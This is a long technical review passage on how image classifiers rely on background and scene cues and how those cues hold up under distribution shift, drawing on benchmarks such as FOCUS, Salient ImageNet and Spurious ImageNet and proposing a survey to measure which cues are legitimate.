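If scenery helps mainly when the object is unclear, it should help more when the object is blurred. In *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*, Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024) tested this with two copies of ResNet-18, one trained on ImageNet to supply object features and the other trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, to supply scene features. They joined the two sets of features, passed them through two further layers, and trained the resulting model to recognise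 24 kinds of object from COCO.

The researchers chose 7,500 photographs that each showed one or two instances of a single kind of object, with the object's bounding box filling at most half of the picture. They used three quarters of the photographs for training. In the test images, they blurred everything inside the box by increasing amounts and left the background sharp.

The joint network was more accurate than either network alone at almost all levels of blur. Its advantage was greatest when the test classes came from different broad groups, such as dogs, airplanes and toilets, which appear in very different places, but it was also more accurate when the test included classes with similar surroundings. The joint network may have done better because blurring the object shifted the object network's features for all images together, away from those of sharp images, but hardly moved the scene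 network's features.

Joshi and colleagues trained two extra layers for the joint network but only a new final layer for each single network, so some of the joint network's advantage could come from the additional training. Comparing it with a joint network built from two object networks would have shown how much. Extra layers would not obviously explain why the advantage grew when the classes had distinct surroundings, so scenery probably accounts for at least part of the advantage.

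The joint network also stayed ahead when the researchers blurred the entire image. A blurred beach still has a band of blue above a band of yellow, which may be enough to rule out an indoor object such as a toilet. Fine detail in the background also helps somewhat. When Xiao and colleagues blurred only the background, ordinary networks did better than with a black background but worse than on Mixed-Same, which used sharp backgrounds from other photographs of the same class.

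Zhu and colleagues' background network did better when the object was small, while their networks given the object did better when it was larger. So the background is most informative when the object is hardest to recognise. A classifier that can locate and enlarge the object avoids some of that difficulty, so the background would add less.

Backgrounds can improve accuracy more on some images than on others, and an average over ImageNet doesn't show this difference. In the invented example of cows and camels, all of the gain came from images in which the animal was unclear. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, so ImageNet averages probably understate how much context helps in collections where objects are small, blurred or partly hidden.

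## What happens when photographs come from new settings

Photographs from a new source may keep the link between object and background that Mixed-Rand deliberately breaks. Ships are usually on water whoever takes the picture, so a classifier that uses the water may still do well. A drop in accuracy on Mixed-Rand therefore shows how much accuracy a classifier would lose if backgrounds became uninformative, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in new photographs.

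Comparing how often a background cue appears with each of two classes can show how a shift affects that cue. Choi and Lim found a beach in about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback photographs. Suppose 25% of the photographs of loggerheads, another sea turtle, show one. If the two classes are equally common, a photograph with a beach is about three times as likely to show a leatherback as a loggerhead. The table continues the example with invented numbers.

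| New photographs | Leatherbacks on a beach | Loggerheads on a beach | What a beach indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link kept | 30% | 10% | Leatherback, 3 to 1 |
| Link weakened | 30% | 20% | Leatherback, 1.5 to 1 |
| Link removed | 30% | 30% | Nothing |
| Link reversed | 10% | 30% | Loggerhead, 3 to 1 |

In the first row, beaches are much rarer than in ImageNet, but a beach is just as good evidence when it appears. The ratios apply only to photographs that show a beach, and every other background has its own ratios.

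### Camera traps and household objects

Terra Incognita (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) is a dataset of pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. The background is nearly the same in all pictures from one camera but changes from camera to camera. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which networks learn ten classes from three locations and are tested on 6,122 pictures from a fourth.

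This shift probably affects some cues more than others. If one camera photographed mostly coyotes, a network could learn to associate the hillside at that location with coyotes. That cue is useless at a new location, and misleading if a similar hillside there attracts bobcats. But darkness should still make a nocturnal animal more likely. Accuracy can also fall because of the new camera's angle or its distance from the animals, so the drop alone doesn't measure the effect of scenery.

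ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019) shows many of ImageNet's object classes against more varied backgrounds, which should weaken the link between object and scenery, but it also varies the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) reports that the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models drops by 40–45% on ObjectNet. This figure doesn't separate the effect of backgrounds from the effects of rotation and viewpoint. For example, a chair on its side in a bathroom may be hard to recognise because of the bathroom or because it is on its side. ObjectNet is also limited to objects that people can easily move, so it doesn't test animals and large vehicles, whose habitats and roads are among the most obvious background cues.

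### FOCUS: common and uncommon settings

Kattakinda and Feizi built FOCUS to test such classes. They searched the web for ten kinds of animal and vehicle in particular settings, with queries such as "bird indoors", and paid workers to check the results and record the time of day, the weather and the location. This left about 21,000 photographs. The researchers counted night, rain, snowfall and fog as uncommon for every class, and chose uncommon locations for each class separately, such as grass for ships.

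They then tested eight networks, seven of them trained on ImageNet, and compared accuracy on images with common and uncommon values of each attribute. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four of the networks.

| Network | Uncommon time (night) | Uncommon weather | Uncommon location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
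| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

The location column is the best evidence about backgrounds, because fog and snow can hide the object as well as change the background. The location gap was between 15 and 20 points for all eight networks. The photographs are unedited, so the loss can't come from seams or black rectangles.

Other differences could explain part of the gap. The comparison pools all ten classes, so the gap also depends on whether the harder classes appear more often in uncommon locations. The objects can differ too. An aircraft on water is usually a seaplane, while ImageNet's aircraft classes are airliners and warplanes. The scoring also counts any answer outside the 226 ImageNet categories that match the ten classes as an error. ResNet-50 labelled one picture "seashore", which counts as an error but may describe part of the scene.

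Kattakinda and Feizi also retrained the last layer in seven of the networks on 70% of FOCUS. On the remaining images, ViT-B/16 gained 40% in accuracy when one attribute was uncommon and 56% when two were. Kattakinda and Feizi interpret the gains as better attention to the object. But no image in FOCUS has the label "seashore", so the networks may also have learned to stop giving answers like that one.

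Across all of FOCUS, a collection that deliberately includes unusual settings, water is still strong evidence for a ship. Based on the published counts, water appears in about 91% of the ship photographs and in no more than 25% of those of any other class. The link reverses among only the photographs taken in uncommon locations, because the ships there are on grass or indoors and the objects on water are mostly from other classes.

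The drop of 15 to 20 points applies to photographs taken in uncommon locations, so the drop in overall accuracy depends on how common such photographs are. If they made up 5% of a user's photographs, a 20-point gap would lower overall accuracy by one point. For a user who photographs only boats in dry storage, overall accuracy would fall by the full 20 points.

CounterAnimal, a 2024 test set by Wang, Lin and colleagues, similarly compares real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. According to Li, its makers found that photographs that are hard for one family of CLIP-type vision-language models are also hard for other families. The models may have learned the same background cues from similar web photographs, or the pictures may be hard for another reason, such as a partly hidden animal.

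### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues showed that models with higher accuracy on the original test tend to have higher accuracy on a shifted one too, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If relying on backgrounds did serious harm, the networks that had learned ImageNet's regularities best might instead do worst on new photographs.

The relation is close to a straight line if one converts both accuracies to probits. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state the condition as

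|Φ⁻¹(original accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of f)| ≤ ε for every model f

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a sets the slope of the line, and ε is the largest departure allowed. If a is positive, models that are better on the original test are also better on the new one. If a is negative, they are worse.

Accuracy on the line describes the order of the models, not how much accuracy they lose, so all of them could lose 20 points and still lie on a line. Accuracy fell on Li's hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, but its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.93 on new photographs, compared with 0.87 over all combinations. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harmful backgrounds weakened the relation.

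The pattern doesn't show that the better models ignore backgrounds either. In the cow and camel example, the rule that used the background did better than the object-only rule until the background's reliability fell below 60%. A shift can therefore make a cue much less reliable without changing which model is better.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images, each containing several settings. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best specialised methods designed to avoid unreliable cues. If background cues stay useful in the new settings, a method that removes them has little to gain, which could help explain this result.

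### Benchmarks that keep the cue useful

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks can't detect reliance on spurious cues because the shift between training and test images doesn't make those cues harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse or become much weaker relative to noise.

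Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on new X-rays of treated patients but miss the condition in untreated patients, who don't have the tube. Testing would reveal the problem only if it included untreated patients.

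Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets for testing models in new settings and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the original setting also tended to have higher accuracy in the new one. They argue that these datasets are "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious cues. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations between these cues and the labels.

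Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. If people will use the classifier on photographs with the same links between objects and scenery, a test that keeps those links is appropriate. But it can't show that the classifier would work where the links are different.

Not every harmful shift may produce a visible break in the line. Networks differ both in how well they recognise objects and in how much they use backgrounds, and a better network could gain more from recognising objects well than it loses from using backgrounds. Li's hardest pairing may be an example, although Li chose it for its difficulty, not because it reverses ImageNet's own links between objects and backgrounds.

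Label errors also affect the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had linked the geographic region to the label, then tested them on the original test set, which lacks that added link. When the training labels were clean, models that were more accurate on images with the link were also more accurate on images without it, so removing the artificial cue was not enough to reverse the relation. It became negative only when the researchers randomly corrupted many of the labels and trained the models until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The noise probability was extreme, at 0.5, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ImageNet, although ImageNet also has label errors, such as mislabelled ferrets.

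### OODSelect: failures hidden in the average

A test set may keep a cue in most of its photographs and reverse it in a minority. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such minorities. They trained hundreds or thousands of networks, depending on the dataset (2,980 for Terra Incognita), and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a subset of a given size on which networks with higher original accuracy tended to do worse. It gave each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights in small steps to make the correlation between original accuracy and subset accuracy as negative as possible.

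Across all the pictures from Terra Incognita's fourth location, the correlation between networks' performance there and at the original locations was 0.89. On a chosen subset of 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. Networks that did better at the original locations therefore usually did worse on this subset, but the other 84% of the pictures outweighed it in the overall score.

The researchers chose the subset with one group of networks and measured the final correlation with another, so the correlation doesn't merely reflect peculiarities of the networks used in the search. In their X-ray data, the result held even when the two groups came from different families of architecture. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero in the most frequently misclassified images, so ordinary difficulty doesn't produce the reversal.

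The size of the affected subset varied greatly between datasets. With a correlation of −0.3 as the cutoff, the largest subset was 25% of the images for Terra Incognita, about 30% for VLCS (which combines four photograph collections), about 75% for a collection of chest X-rays, and only 6% for PACS, where the test images are sketches. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues say that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of combining different kinds of image. In the published version, they say only that it can be one, which fits the range of subset sizes better.

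These findings are weaker evidence about backgrounds than about averages, because the algorithm chooses images by the networks' answers rather than by what is in the background. In Terra Incognita, the chosen pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out included centred bobcats in daylight. The two groups differ in lighting and in how visible the animal is, as well as in surroundings. Automatically generated descriptions of the chosen pictures mentioned frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers did not find this method consistent.

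Mislabelled test images could also contribute to the reversal. If a picture of a coyote is labelled "bobcat", a good network will answer "coyote" and be marked wrong, while a poor one may answer "bobcat" by mistake and be marked right. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because almost every network gets those images wrong. To attribute the reversal to backgrounds, someone would have to change the backgrounds of the chosen pictures and check whether the better networks recovered.

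Vision-language models didn't show the reversal. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models without further training, the correlation on the chosen Terra Incognita images was 0.84. They caution against calling this robustness. The models weren't trained specifically on the original locations, and their training data from the web may have included neither set of images or both.

### Learning what the background now means

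An unstable cue can be worth keeping if a classifier can learn what it means in the new setting. Eastwood and colleagues' method does this with the help of a reliable cue, as the cow and camel example shows.

Suppose that judging by the animal alone gives the right answer 79.5% of the time for both classes, in the old setting and the new one. Among new photographs taken in the desert, let c be the unknown share of cows. The object classifier will answer "cow" for 79.5% of the cows and, by mistake, for 20.5% of the camels. The share of "cow" answers, s, is therefore

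s = 0.795c + 0.205(1 − c), which gives c = (s − 0.205) / 0.59

If the classifier labels 67.7% of the desert photographs "cow", the estimate is c = 80%. A desert background, which used to indicate a camel, now indicates a cow, and a classifier can learn this from unlabelled photographs.

The calculation assumes that the object classifier's mistakes don't depend on the background once the class is fixed. Networks trained on ordinary photographs violate this assumption, since they make more errors on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same. Suppose that 80% of the desert animals are cows, but because of the sand, the network labels only 40% of the photographs "cow". The formula then gives c = 33%, so the method still treats the desert as evidence for camels and reinforces the network's error.

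The argument is sound as probability theory, and the synthetic experiments described earlier support it where the reliable cue is known in advance. For photographs, the method needs an object classifier that is already nearly independent of scenery and whose error rate in the new setting is known. A network trained on composites with random backgrounds comes closer to this than one trained on whole photographs. The method also needs enough unlabelled pictures from one setting to estimate the new relation, so it can't help with a single odd photograph.

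### Averaging many unreliable cues

Another argument for keeping unstable cues is that the errors they cause may cancel out. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a CLIP model from before and after further training on ImageNet. On each of five ImageNet variants (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet), the averaged network correctly classified many images that both original networks got wrong.

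Their explanation uses three classes: dogs, cows and camels. One network recognises an animal by its shape and the ground beneath it, and the other by its shape and its fur. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the networks produce these scores:

| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and ground | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
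| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right because the unreliable cues favor different classes, while shape favors the correct class in both networks. If grass and fur had both favored "cow", the average would also have been wrong.

The theory behind this example makes a strong assumption about the shift. In training, every spurious cue matches the label perfectly. In the new setting, each cue independently becomes random with probability p, and a random cue still matches the right class a third of the time, so each cue is correct with probability 1 − 2p/3. At p = 1 the cue gives no information about the label. The theory therefore covers cues whose link to the label weakens or disappears, but not cues whose link reverses.

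Suppose that a classifier ignores the object and chooses among three classes by a vote of three background cues, with ties broken at random. When a cue is wrong, it is equally likely to indicate either wrong class. If each cue is correct 60% of the time and the cues fail independently, the vote is correct 69.6% of the time. If they always fail together, the vote is no better than one cue. If the link between cues and classes reverses, so that each cue is correct only 20% of the time but they still fail independently, the vote is correct 16.8% of the time, which is worse than a single cue.

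*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes background features that point to exactly one wrong class, as the sea points to "ship", from those that point weakly to several. The paper reports that combining networks helps with the second kind. Combining them is therefore unlikely to cancel errors caused by a strong, specific scene, especially if every network in the group has learned to associate that scene with the same class.

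Lin and colleagues also found that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP overconfident on new kinds of image, so its errors carry too much weight in WiSE-FT's average. When they repeated the training with two techniques that reduce overconfidence, accuracy on the five variants was on average about 1.9 points higher than with ordinary WiSE-FT.

This gain supports the advice to calibrate cues before combining them, but it is weak evidence about backgrounds in particular. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so it should keep many of the original links between objects and backgrounds. ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch change the style of the pictures, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Only ObjectNet deliberately varies backgrounds, along with viewpoint and rotation. Averaging may help on these sets by improving recognition of the objects,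 without any background effects cancelling out.

### How to tell what a shift does to a background cue

Someone who plans to use a classifier on photographs from a new source can check the background cues directly with a labelled sample from that source.

1. **Sample the photographs that the classifier will receive.** A search for unusual examples, as in FOCUS, shows how a classifier fails but not how often. If there are several sources, such as different cameras, keep them separate, because a cue may reverse in one and survive in another.

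2. **Compare the classes that the classifier might confuse.** Record the background of each photograph and calculate the ratio from the turtle example for both the old and the new images. Small samples can mislead. If 20 of 200 leatherbacks and 10 of 200 loggerheads appear on a beach, the estimated ratio is 2 to 1, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 4, so the link may have weakened, disappeared or stayed as strong as before.

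3. **Test for cues that nobody listed.** Train a network on the old photographs with the objects removed, then test it on held-out old backgrounds and on the new ones, prepared in the same way. Shuffle the labels to find the accuracy expected by chance. Similar accuracy on both sets suggests that the links survived, a fall towards chance suggests that they weakened, and accuracy below chance suggests a reversal. These results can differ between classes, so the average isn't enough.

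4. **Check whether the new backgrounds carry different information.** A fall to chance can mean that the scenery no longer predicts the label, or that it does so in a way the old network never learned. Train a second background network on part of the new sample and test it on the rest. If it does well where the first network failed, the scenery is still informative, but the classifier has to learn its new meaning.

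5. **Test the objects separately.** Compare accuracy on old and new objects without their scenery, by cropping or cutting them out. If accuracy falls here too, the objects or the way people photographed them have changed, and the background is at most part of the problem.

6. **Compare the cues where the object is unclear.** Take the new photographs in which the object is small, blurred or partly hidden, and count how often the object alone and the old background network each give the right label. As in the example of cows and camels, a weakened background is still worth using if it is more reliable than the object in these photographs.

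## Telling legitimate background cues from harmful ones, and counting them

Researchers must know that a classifier uses a background cue before they can check whether the cue survives in new photographs. ImageNet has too many images for people to find such cues by browsing, so two research groups have searched all 1,000 classes with partly automatic methods. One found 630 features that lie outside the object, and the other found 322 that it considers harmful. Subtracting the second number from the first doesn't give the number of legitimate cues, because the two counts come from different networks and different tests.

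### Salient ImageNet: features on and off the object

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined individual units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores. This layer has 2,048 units, and the strength of each unit's response varies from image to image. The network was robust, meaning that it had been trained on images altered slightly to make it fail. Units in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise, such as a spider's legs.

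A network calculates the score for a class by multiplying each unit's activation by a weight and adding up the results. Singla and Feizi therefore measured how much unit j matters for class i as

importance(i, j) = weight(i, j) × average activation of j

where the average covers the training images that the network assigns to class i. They kept the five most important units for each class.

Five crowd workers then judged each unit. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the pixels responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. In one picture, the heatmap covered both a cougar and wires, but the altered version showed that the unit responded to the wires.

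The workers chose whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers classified the feature as spurious if a majority chose either of the last two answers, and as core otherwise. An earlier version of the task defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's legs as spurious, because people can still recognise a dog without seeing its legs. The final version avoids this problem by using only the feature's location, so it doesn't test whether the feature is useful.

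The original study covered 232 classes, most of them chosen because networks were unusually accurate or inaccurate on them. It found that 160 of 1,160 features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes, and the combined dataset is called Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Class-feature pairs judged core | 4,370 | 87.4% of 5,000 pairs |
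| Class-feature pairs judged spurious | 630 | 12.6% of 5,000 pairs |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 357 | 35.7% of classes |
| Classes with only spurious features | 15 | 1.5% of classes |

The counts published for the two rounds add up to 628 spurious pairs, not 630, but the difference is too small to matter.

These are class-feature pairs rather than separate features, because one unit can be important for several classes. For example, a unit that probably responds to mountains counts as spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski, but as core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes.

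The list of 630 is also incomplete. In the original study, spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth most important units, so a search beyond the top five would probably find more. The method may also miss cues that have no particular location in the image. But some of the 630 are doubtful. When workers checked whether each unit highlighted the same thing across a larger set of images, they confirmed 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, leaving 83 spurious pairs unconfirmed.

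### How many of the 630 are scenery?

All 630 belong to the background, but it is still worth distinguishing scenery from separate objects, because a lake and a bird feeder may have different effects in new photographs. The instructions to the workers gave water behind an albatross as an example of background and a tree branch under a bird as an example of a separate object.

The published totals combine the "background" and "separate object" answers, so they don't show how many of the 630 are scenery. Some pairs may not have a clear type. A feature counted as spurious if two workers chose "background", one chose "separate object" and two chose "main object", although no answer had a majority. Singla and Feizi released the workers' anonymised answers, so a count should be possible at least for the 160 features in the original study.

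The published work shows only that the 630 spurious features include many separate objects, since *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) lists co-occurring objects among the most common types of cue. The paper also reports that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. A car's body, for example, is spurious for "car wheel" but core for several kinds of car. This percentage doesn't measure the share of separate objects, because ImageNet also has classes for scenery, such as "lakeshore", for which water is core.

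### A stricter test: cues that trigger the class by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. They accept that other spurious features can be harmless, since people also use context to become more confident.

Their method also starts from the last layer of a robust ResNet-50, but it looks for combinations of units. For each class, they multiplied the unit activations by the class's weights and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images of a class differ most. The score of class k for an image x then becomes a sum:

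score of k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + α₃(x) + …

Each α is the contribution of one component. A feeder that appears in only some of the hummingbird photographs makes them differ from the rest, so it can get its own component. Salient ImageNet is more likely to miss such a feature because it ranks units by their average contribution, and several of the top five can respond to nearly the same thing. It missed the feeder, although one is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

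The researchers examined the 128 components with the most variation in each class. Starting from a plain grey picture, an algorithm made limited changes that increased a component's contribution as much as possible. The ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class went to a human labeller. The labeller marked a component as spurious if three things held:

- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object;
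- the five training images with the highest contribution consistently showed the same thing;
- the heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class and produced 337 features. A second person removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 features in 233 classes.

At that stage, the evidence that these features could make a classifier predict a class came from generated pictures. To test this on real photographs, the researchers chose 100 of the features and searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages. For each feature, they kept 75 pictures that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class, and in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the object absent. These 7,500 pictures make up *Spurious ImageNet*. The 322 features are therefore those that two people judged harmful, and fewer than a third of them were tested on real photographs.

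#### The fireboat and the fountain

A fireboat sprays water to put out fires, and photographs of one often show the jet. Many fountains also have a jet. ImageNet has classes for both fireboats and fountains, but jets are more common in its fireboat photographs. Classifiers therefore learned to treat a jet as evidence for "fireboat", and they mislabel many photographs of fountains as fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues call the jet of water a shared spurious feature. It is spurious for "fireboat" but core for fountains, since many fountains have one. It affects ordinary test accuracy because ImageNet contains fountains too. The model's mistake is in how much weight it gives the jet. Whether a jet favours "fireboat" in practice depends on how many fireboats and fountains the user photographs, and most users will probably photograph far more fountains.

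#### The hummingbird feeder

Classifiers label pictures of hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds even when no bird is present. ImageNet has no class for feeders, so this error hardly appears in its test scores. Neuhaus and colleagues call it a class extension because the classifier applies the label to images outside the class.

The lack of a feeder class also makes the error less serious than it looks. An ImageNet classifier has to assign one of 1,000 labels, and "hummingbird" may be the most sensible one for an empty feeder. Errors on photographs of bees on a feeder are more serious, because the classifiers still label them "hummingbird" even though the bee is visible and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

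*Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the red-flower cue for hummingbirds depends partly on colour. A classifier labelled a red flower as a hummingbird but gave a different answer when the researchers changed the flower's colour. Colour wasn't sufficient, because a backpack with the red flower's style did not trigger the label.

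#### The test set doesn't mislead every classifier equally

MaungMaung and colleagues also measured how often four classifiers gave the expected wrong label on parts of Spurious ImageNet.

| Classifier | Hummingbird | Fireboat | Koala | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.0% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 37.3% | 68.0% | 50.7% | 97.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
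| ViT-B/16 | 33.3% | 45.3% | 38.7% | 97.3% |

With 75 pictures per class, the sampling error is up to about 11 points either way, but the differences for hummingbirds are much larger. A feature can therefore be harmful in one classifier and much less so in another. These rates don't apply to feeders or water jets in general, since the test pictures were chosen partly because classifiers got them wrong.

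Neuhaus and colleagues use a score that depends less on the exact label. It is the chance that a real photo of the class receives a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the cue. A perfect classifier would score 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on the standard ImageNet set, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus. More labels seem to reduce the problem, although the larger version also has more images. Flagpoles and bookshops remained difficult.

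Chat models that accept images can answer that an object is absent instead of having to choose among 1,000 labels. Even so, *SpurLens* identifies a feeder as the strongest cue for "bird" in the model LLaVA. When pictures contained strong cues, the models falsely reported COCO objects at least 5 times as often and ImageNet objects at least 18 times as often, averaged over classes. An 18-fold increase can still mean a low rate if false reports are very rare without the cue. *DASH* (2025) describes an automatic search for such errors, using prompts about things that often accompany an object but never about the object or its parts.

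### Why neither count gives the share of legitimate cues

Salient ImageNet found that 12.6% of important features lie off the object. This figure doesn't show how many of them are legitimate, which depends on whether they still hold where the model is used and whether they leave its predictions unchanged when the object is clear. Salient ImageNet counts a sensible cue, such as water for an otter, as spurious, just as it does an accidental one.

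The 322 features come from a search for failures, so their number doesn't measure how common failures are. It would also be wrong to divide 322 by 630 and report a rate of 51%, because the two lists overlap only partly. The feeder, for instance, is on the shorter list but not the longer one. A cue can be legitimate even if it triggers the class when the object is absent. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of birds and insects, a feeder helps a classifier recognise 30 blurred hummingbirds but makes it mislabel 5 blurred bees. The feeder would raise accuracy on these photographs by 2.5 points, even if the classifier also called every empty feeder a hummingbird.

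Neither count measures how much accuracy a cue adds, and neither group tested which of its cues still predict the label in a representative new collection of images. Two related analyses come closer to measuring help and harm, but both have problems.

#### Photographs with and without the cue

Wang and colleagues used the spurious units from Salient ImageNet to rank the images in each of the 357 affected classes. They standardised each unit's activation within the class and averaged the results, so an otter in rippling water ranks above one on land. They then compared 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class.

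All the networks scored 10 to 30 points lower without the cues. The drop varied much more between classes than between networks, and different networks tended to do poorly on the same classes (average correlation 0.69). This suggests that the cues come mainly from the training data, not from the design of the network.

In 15.7% of the classes, networks did worse when the cue was present. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2 points lower. But in the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the images with strong cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with weak cues. A classifier that names the car in a picture labelled "car wheel" has made only a small mistake, so even the 15.7% may overstate the harm.

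The comparison doesn't establish that the cues help in the other 84%, because it uses different photographs, and an otter on land may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the missing water. The photographs also come from ImageNet's own validation set, so they don't show whether a cue persists outside that dataset.

#### Errors that involve the cue

Singla and colleagues looked instead at their robust network's mistakes. For each class, they compared the images the network wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the misassigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes, the pattern was the opposite. The researchers say that spurious features hurt in 85% of these 101 classes, although 84 out of 101 is 83%.

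A sensible use of background cues would produce the same pattern. When the object doesn't support the wrong label an image was given, the support usually has to come from elsewhere in the image. In the invented example of cows and camels, the best rule follows the background whenever the animal is unclear. It mislabels 10.5% of the images, and 10 of those percentage points come from following the background. Nearly all its errors therefore look like harm from the background, although using the background raised accuracy by 10 points.

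Singla and colleagues recognise that spurious features can help. In one photograph, most of a matchstick is outside the frame, but the network uses the flame to label the image correctly. They also warn that removing all such features could have unintended effects.

### What can be concluded about the share

The share of "spurious" cues that are legitimate is unknown, and the published counts don't show whether it is more than half. Most of the cues probably keep some predictive value in ordinary web photographs, since networks usually do better when the cues are present, and water was still strong evidence for a ship in FOCUS. But this is a guess from indirect evidence, and FOCUS covers only ten broad classes.

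The share that also doesn't interfere when the object is clear could be much smaller. For example, in Singla and Feizi's study, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of images of the drake, a male duck. Adding noise to any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The heatmaps used to place the noise are imprecise, and noise on water may cover more of the picture than noise on a head. But the researchers found similar trends across classes when they made the amounts of noise comparable.

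There is also no single share to find, since it depends on both the classifier and the photographs.

### A survey that would measure it

Researchers could start a survey by combining the 630 pairs with the 322 components and merging those that show the same thing in the same class. They should record whether each cue is scenery or a separate object, which would also answer the earlier question about the 630 pairs. If they then drew a random sample of 200 cues, the sampling error on the final share would be at most about 7 percentage points either way. The result would apply only to cues that these two methods can find.

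For each cue, the researchers would need photographs from the intended source, collected without searching for the cue. With 200 photographs of the class and 200 photographs of the classes that the classifier is most likely to confuse with it, they could calculate the same ratio as for the turtles on beaches. People who can't see the classifier's answers should decide whether each photograph contains the cue.

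The researchers could measure the accuracy gained from the cue by replacing it with neutral scenery and counting how many answers become wrong and how many become right. They would also need a control that replaces the cue with another example of the same cue, for the same reason that Mixed-Rand needs Mixed-Same.

Unedited photographs should supplement these tests, because the choice of method can change the conclusion. When Singla and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings, the difference in effect was smallest for the transformer versions of CLIP, which suggests that they relied heavily on the surroundings. But when Wang and colleagues compared unedited photographs with and without background cues, CLIP did better without the cues than expected from its accuracy with them.

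The next test is whether the cue overrides a clear object. Researchers could select objects that people recognise from a crop alone, paste them onto backgrounds that are cues for another class, and count how many of the model's answers change to that class. Fatima and colleagues built similar composites by placing box turtles and dogs on backgrounds from the classes that were easiest to identify without the object.

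Researchers should decide in advance what makes a cue legitimate. For example, they might require the 95% interval for its ratio to lie above 1 and the rate at which it overrides clear objects to be reliably below 5%. Some cues would remain undecided. If 110 of 200 cues passed, 50 failed and 40 were unclear, the legitimate share of the sample would be between 55% and 75%. Researchers should also weight each cue by the number of photographs it affects, since one common habitat may matter more than a dozen rare props.

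At 400 photographs per cue, the survey would need up to 80,000, more than ImageNet's validation set contains. Classes could share some comparison photographs, which would lower the total.

### A decision procedure for a single cue

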